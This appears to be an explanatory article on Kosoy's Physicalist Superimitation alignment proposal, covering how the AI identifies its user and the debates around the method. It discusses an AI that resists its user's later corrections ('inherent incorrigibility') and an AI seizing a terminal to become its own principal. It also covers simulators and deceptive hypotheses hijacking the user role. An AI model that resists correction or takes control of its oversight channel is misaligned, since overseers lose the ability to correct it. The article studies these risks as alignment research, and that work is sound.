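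The newer version of the bridge transform, the operation that determines which programs are running, may complicate this repair. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that making a hypothesis more specific can add possibilities under this version. In its example, a hypothesis that leaves everything open implies that physics has no connection to computations, while a more specific one implies that a computation is running. The AI's code could therefore stop counting as running under a coarser hypothesis merely because that hypothesis is vague. The AI would presumably have to compare the coarser hypothesis with and without the change in the typist's behaviour. Kosoy listed major conceptual holes in the definition of precursors among her main concerns about the proposal.

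### Cones, thresholds and a ten-second limit

Kosoy separates the typist from her Stone Age ancestor by measuring how quickly influence can travel between an agent and the AI. If the AI produces a random output, the strength of its link to the typist is the mutual information between that output and what she observes shortly afterwards. The output has to be random because a predictable one carries no information, even if she sees it perfectly. Reversing the roles gives the strength of the link from her to the AI.

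Everything that the AI could have influenced since it started forms a causal cone that widens into the future. Everything that could have influenced the AI by some later time *t* forms a second cone, which widens into the past. An agent is in both cones if the AI can reach it and it can then reach the AI before *t*. When *t* is small, only nearby agents qualify. Kosoy describes the test in words, but one way to write it for an agent H is

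I( random output of the AI ; what H observes ) ≥ *b*

I( random action of H after that ; what the AI observes by time *t* ) ≥ *b*

where *b* is a threshold in bits.

Suppose the AI in the typist's room displays characters from a set of 256. A character drawn at random carries log₂ 256 = 8 bits. The typist sees each character a tenth of a second later, so the link to her carries all 8 bits. If she looked away one time in ten, it would carry an average of 7.2 bits per character. Her keyboard has 64 keys, so a random keypress carries 6 bits, and it reaches the AI almost at once. The colleague also gets 8 bits from each character, but only when he opens the log an hour later.

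With a limit of ten seconds and a threshold of 5 bits, the typist is in both cones and the colleague isn't. The colleague might affect the AI during those ten seconds, for instance by unplugging a router, but nothing the AI has displayed could have reached him yet. If the designers set the limit at a day, his notes on the log might reach the AI in time, and he would qualify too.

Kosoy expects the link from the AI to the user to be nearly perfect, since the user can see every symbol on the display. The link from the user back to the AI is weaker, because the AI's sensors can't measure every nerve signal that leaves the user's brain. Kosoy first proposed setting *t* to a value that should leave only the user in both cones, then selecting the agent that stays in them at the highest threshold. In the room, this would be the typist, who stays in both cones until the threshold passes 6 bits. She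 later changed the rule so that every agent inside fixed limits counts as a user. The AI discards any hypothesis that has no user or more than one.

She also sketched a definition of causal influence that uses only the bridge transform. The AI applies the transform once to find which programs are running. It then treats the findings about some chosen programs as physical facts and applies the transform again to find which programs' outputs affected whether the chosen ones ran. The definition also covers influence on what an agent observes, because a program receiving a given input is itself a computation. Kosoy wasn't sure which of two ways to do the middle step is correct. A related result in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* is that if one computation runs exactly when a second gives a certain result, the second must be at least partly running too.

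The simplest full version of Physicalist Superimitation puts the pieces together as follows:

1. For each hypothesis, find all the agents.
2. Find the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, counting in each one the utility of that hypothesis's user.

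Different hypotheses can have different users, so the last step may mix the typist's wishes with somebody else's. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests refining this by having the AI also infer what each possible user believes, then work out a Nash bargain between them, which is the policy that maximises the product of their gains over a fallback (here, the policy from step 4). All of this specifies what the AI should optimise, but nobody yet has an algorithm that could carry it out, even approximately.

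### Who else is in the room

The rule is easy to apply when the typist is alone with the AI and harder when she isn't. The candidates below all get 8 bits from each character, and the last column shows the result of applying the ten-second limit and 5-bit threshold.

| Candidate | Delay before a character arrives | Bits that reach the AI from one action | In both cones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typist | 0.1 seconds | 6 | Yes |
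| Colleague | 1 hour | 6, from his own keyboard | No |
| Friend beside the typist | 0.1 seconds | 1.6 | No |
| Logging program | 0.001 seconds | 8 | Yes |
| AI assistant that rewrites messages | 0.01 seconds | 8 | Yes |

The friend reads the screen over the typist's shoulder, and the camera can detect only whether he nods, shakes his head or keeps still. Three equally likely signals carry about 1.6 bits, so he falls short of the threshold. If the threshold were 1 bit, or if a sharper camera could distinguish 64 of his gestures, both he and the typist would count as users. Kosoy's earlier rule could still pick the typist in the first case, because she would still qualify at a higher threshold, but in the second case the two would be tied.

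Under the later rule, the AI would discard this hypothesis in either case. If two people are at the screen, the AI has then discarded the correct description of the room and plans from incorrect ones, such as one in which the friend is a lifelike dummy. The rule is therefore safe only if the designers make sure that the real room has a single user.

The logging program closes the loop a hundred times faster than the typist does. The precursor test may not exclude it, because a program that was already running could have crashed the computer before anyone started the AI. The agency measure does exclude it. The program copies whatever arrives into a file, so it should score close to zero, and something that isn't an agent can't be the user. The designers have to set the required score low enough to include the typist but high enough to exclude her equipment.

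An assistant that rewrites messages is more dangerous. Suppose it cuts each of the AI's messages to a quarter of its characters before the typist sees it, so that she gets an average of about 2 bits per character the AI sends. It also rewrites her replies, so that about 1.5 of the 6 bits in each keypress survive. At a threshold of 1 bit, both she and the assistant are in the loop, and the AI discards the hypothesis. At a threshold of 5 bits, only the assistant is in the loop, so the hypothesis has exactly one user and the AI keeps it. The AI would then try to work out what the assistant wants.

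The precursor test excludes the assistant if it arrived after the AI had started. If the assistant was there before and could have blocked the installation, it passes. PreDCA's classifier, which relied on a model of human cognition, was supposed to exclude earlier AIs, but Kosoy no longer thinks such a model is necessary. She warns designers to set the required agency score correctly and to make sure that the room contains no other agents, or they risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which a teleporter combines a scientist with a fly he hadn't noticed was in there with him. Designers can keep other agents out of a laboratory easily enough, but this is hard in an office where an assistant already handles the messages.

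The loop has to hold during the AI's early history, so it matters a great deal who is at the keyboard when the AI starts. If the colleague covers for the typist that morning, the colleague is the user. The proposal resembles a fixed port in this respect, but the AI looks for the agent behind the port and takes that agent's values as its goal. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* raises a familiar worry about such ports. If designers define the AI's principal as the agent with access to a certain terminal, the AI may seize the terminal and become its own principal. Kosoy's AI would gain nothing by seizing the terminal later, because that would change neither the early loop nor the list of precursors.

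The post also expresses doubt that anyone can define a particular person with mathematical precision, and includes a challenge to readers to write a formula for their favourite human. Kosoy's answer is, in effect, to identify the person by her position, as "whoever is sitting across from me" does without any personal details. A commenter proposed that a language model could specify the person in ordinary words, which are far more compact than formulas. The reply was that training such a model by reward tends to shift its use of words away from their usual meanings and towards whatever earns reward.

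### The user before the AI's first word

The AI can also use the causal links to tell when it begins to influence the user. In the room, this is a tenth of a second after the first character appears. The AI takes the typist's values from the program that was running before that moment, so it has no incentive to change her. The program also determines what she would do in situations she had not yet faced, so the AI isn't limited to a record of what she did. If several programs behave identically, Kosoy would probably have the AI choose the one with the simplest description.

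The AI can presumably still treat what the typist does later as evidence about the earlier program. Suppose she wanted a garden in spring, when the AI started, and in June she tells it to stop digging. If she has found a rare orchid in the yard, the AI may learn from her message about the orchid or about how much she cares for wild flowers. Her original values favour stopping, so it stops. If instead the AI's own remarks have put her off gardens, her new wish counts only as far as she would have wanted it to in spring.

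The protection therefore limits her ability to correct the AI. Kosoy lists this "inherent incorrigibility" as a weakness. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the right precursors, it will defer to the users only as much as the inferred utility function requires. Many people would want their later decisions respected, and an accurate utility function would include that preference. This is most dangerous when the AI has made a mistake. If it has picked the colleague instead of the typist, it will treat her protests as a bystander's. If it has misread her love of quiet as a dislike of company, it may interpret her complaints on the assumption that she wants to be alone.

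Kosoy hopes that sufficiently powerful interpretability tools would ease the problem, presumably because people could see whom the AI had chosen and what it thought they wanted. She also suggests combining the method with what she calls the Hippocratic principle, to avoid catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. She is fairly pessimistic about basing a design on correctability, because she finds the concept unnatural and hard to formalise. This leaves a considerable gap, since the proposal depends on choosing the right person at the outset.

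### Simulators that join the loop

The rule about several users is mainly a response to the simulation hypothesis, in which distant beings produce the AI's evidence to gain influence over it. Soto asked whether such a simulator could make itself the user. The simulator could slow the simulation down, read each of the AI's outputs before the simulated typist sees it, and respond by microscopically changing what the AI perceives. Its loop with the AI would then be shorter than the typist's.

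Kosoy answered that being the closest agent is not enough, because the typist would still be within the limits. The hypothesis would then have two users, so the AI would discard it. Soto then suggested that the simulator could push the typist outside the limits while staying inside them itself. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, or the evidence will refute it. This includes how the typist and the AI respond to each other, so the simulator can't weaken the causal loop between them.

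Soto pointed out that the AI never knows every physical detail, so a simulator could slightly delay signals in some part of the typist's brain where the AI wouldn't notice. Kosoy said that a small delay would leave the typist within the threshold. In the room example, the typist can see a character and press a key within a second or two, so a simulator would have to delay her replies by eight seconds or more to exceed the ten-second threshold, and the AI would notice that.

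Kosoy raised a more troubling possibility in the same exchange. The simulation might contain only a coarse version of the typist, good enough to produce her keystrokes and camera image but too crude to count as an agent. The simulator would then be the only agent in the loop, and the AI would keep the hypothesis and serve the simulator. The rule failed in the same way with the assistant that rewrites messages, because the typist dropped out of the loop.

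She suggested two solutions. Researchers could define a coarse-grained agent and let such agents count as possible users. Or it might turn out that anything able to pass for the typist under close observation has to be an agent with similar goals, in which case no separate fix is needed. The second idea is plausible for a long and varied conversation, but less so for the first ten seconds, when a few recorded keystrokes might pass for the typist's. However, the simulation has to keep fooling the AI for as long as the AI keeps watching, which becomes harder with a crude copy.

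### Lock-in and the size of the search

Soto worried that the proposal would lock in a future based on the values of whoever is the user when the AI starts. If the user wants to leave large decisions to later generations, the AI would respect that. But Soto still expected the method to have lasting effects in subtler ways, because it points at the messy behaviour of actual people rather than a small set of values that everyone understands. Even a very capable theory might fail to separate what people deeply agree on from the quirks of their civilisation, and some of those quirks could have awful consequences.

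Kosoy doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, people want their present preferences fulfilled, and these may include humanity's long-term flourishing. She sees no further potential that exists independently of anyone's preferences and that the AI could fail to protect. Soto accepted the reasoning but thought most effective altruists would disagree. Her reply also answers the philosophical version of the worry better than the practical one, because someone who is happy to have her own values locked in can still object to locking in an AI's mistaken estimate of them.

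Soto's most general objection, which he called his main worry, was that the AI must search too many hypotheses. The space containing the correct account of the world is enormous, perhaps as large as the space of all programs the AI could have been. Other approaches to alignment also search a huge space and try to prune the dangerous results. Soto saw little reason to expect pruning to be easier with Kosoy's method if it still has to recognise every deceptive hypothesis. He doubted that people could build any procedure that would do this, given how many forms an attack could take.

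Kosoy answered that a wide variety of attacks doesn't make defence impossible. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol resists all attacks in a vast space without listing them one by one, as long as the assumptions of their models and certain widely believed mathematical conjectures hold. Kosoy wants a similar theorem for her AI, and an algorithm that provably approaches the performance the theorem requires. She thinks deep learning probably has undiscovered guarantees of this kind. If so, researchers would need to find them and adapt the method, and otherwise they would need a different algorithm. Soto conceded the point about variety. However, the comparison with cryptography shows only that variety doesn't rule out a defence, and Kosoy doesn't yet have a proof for her AI.

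A commenter also suggested that a hostile optimiser could arise in the procedure that updates the hypotheses, rather than inside any one hypothesis. It could favour hypotheses that were slightly wrong about the human in ways that changed the AI's actions. Kosoy replied that her AI wouldn't rely on unproven shortcuts for updating, because its algorithm's convergence on the correct hypothesis would be proven, or at least backed by a well-supported conjecture. She treats programs that hack the computer they run on as a separate danger. She hopes to give the AI realistic expectations about how rare they are, so that it is neither reckless nor so cautious that it won't compute anything.

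### Why the AI and the user might come to agree

The theorem Kosoy has in mind depends on her Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which states that two agents in the same universe will end up with similar beliefs if both reason as her theory describes, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. The conjecture resembles Robert Aumann's theorem that people who share a prior and know each other's conclusions must agree.

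Agents like AIXI give no such assurance. Each describes the world in terms of its own observations, so two of them can have priors that are formally identical but mean different things. If the AI is far more influential than the typist, simulators have more reason to target it, so it will assign a higher probability to being in a simulation than she does. Even if both believed they were simulated, each would imagine simulators interested in itself.

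Kosoy and Appel removed this privileged point of view from their hypotheses, and the conjecture relies on that. Suppose some beings simulate the room to deceive the AI. The AI watches the typist closely, so the beings must simulate her too. On this theory, a person is wherever her program runs, so the typist should also expect to find herself in the simulation, and she has the same reason as the AI to believe in it.

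If the conjecture is true, the AI won't settle on a deceptive hypothesis that the typist would have rejected given the same evidence. This also fits the alignment standard in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that the AI should maximise the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI may have much more evidence than she does, but it should reason from her prior beliefs. A person deciding which AI to switch on can only judge by her own beliefs, so this is the AI she would rationally choose. The standard doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are true. If the user and the AI both wrongly concluded that they were in a simulation, the AI would act on the error and still meet the standard.

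Several conditions of the conjecture are doubtful for a real typist:

- She may not reason as the theory describes. Kosoy considers this unresolved, and discusses versions of the proposal that model the user as an agent with a privileged point of view after all.
- Her prior may differ from the one the designers give the AI. Kosoy hopes that the difference is small. It wouldn't matter if every mistake were reversible, but some aren't.
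- She and the AI must share most of their evidence. This is reasonable for what happens in the room, but less so if the AI reads millions of documents that she never sees.

An early statement of the conjecture included another possible condition, that the two agents have similar utility functions. Requiring this would be circular, because the AI is supposed to get its utility function by identifying the user correctly. Kosoy admitted that this might make the argument "a useless tautology", though she hoped a mathematical treatment of self-reference could rescue it. The 2023 version leaves the condition out, but the conjecture is unproven, so the condition may still be needed.

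### What has a proof

Kosoy expected the proposal to pass through three stages. An informal model comes first, then a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a model realistic enough that someone could conceivably build it. In 2023 she placed it at the first stage. Its parts have reached very different levels of certainty:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Which programs a hypothesis implies are running | Exact definitions, with proofs of basic properties |
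| How well an agent built on these hypotheses learns | No guarantees as of April 2025 |
| Precursors, causal cones and user identification | Definitions and arguments that are partly or wholly informal |
| Agreement between the user and the AI | An informal conjecture |
| Alignment of the complete system | A goal for a future theorem |

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves results only about the first row. For example, applying the newer bridge transform to a hypothesis about computations leaves it unchanged, and a mixture of such hypotheses is another of the same kind. These results suggest that the definitions are mathematically natural, which the post describes as weak evidence. It calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in the framework. To build one, researchers would have to define the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best it could have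 done, and then prove that the regret stays small. Without this, nobody could prove that the AI learns who the user is before it does something irreversible.

Later work has mostly gone into these foundations. Kosoy, now research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), announced papers in 2025 on infra-Bayesian regret bounds and on a form of online learning. She has said that the agenda has more open problems ready to work on than it has researchers. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked donors for money to hire a third researcher and described Physicalist Superimitation as "one candidate approach". The request raised nothing. As of 2026, the proposal has a new name but apparently no published toy model of user identification.

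*The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* says that very few people understand the assumptions behind COSI well enough to question them. It expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she hopes to build one based on COSI or a descendant of it, but only after the theory is much further developed. She wants to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, connect them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models using interpretability tools derived from the theory.

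Her last condition is that waiting for stronger evidence is no longer feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause. She said CORAL would support a global moratorium that also applied to its own work. Without one, CORAL doesn't promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects will never come.
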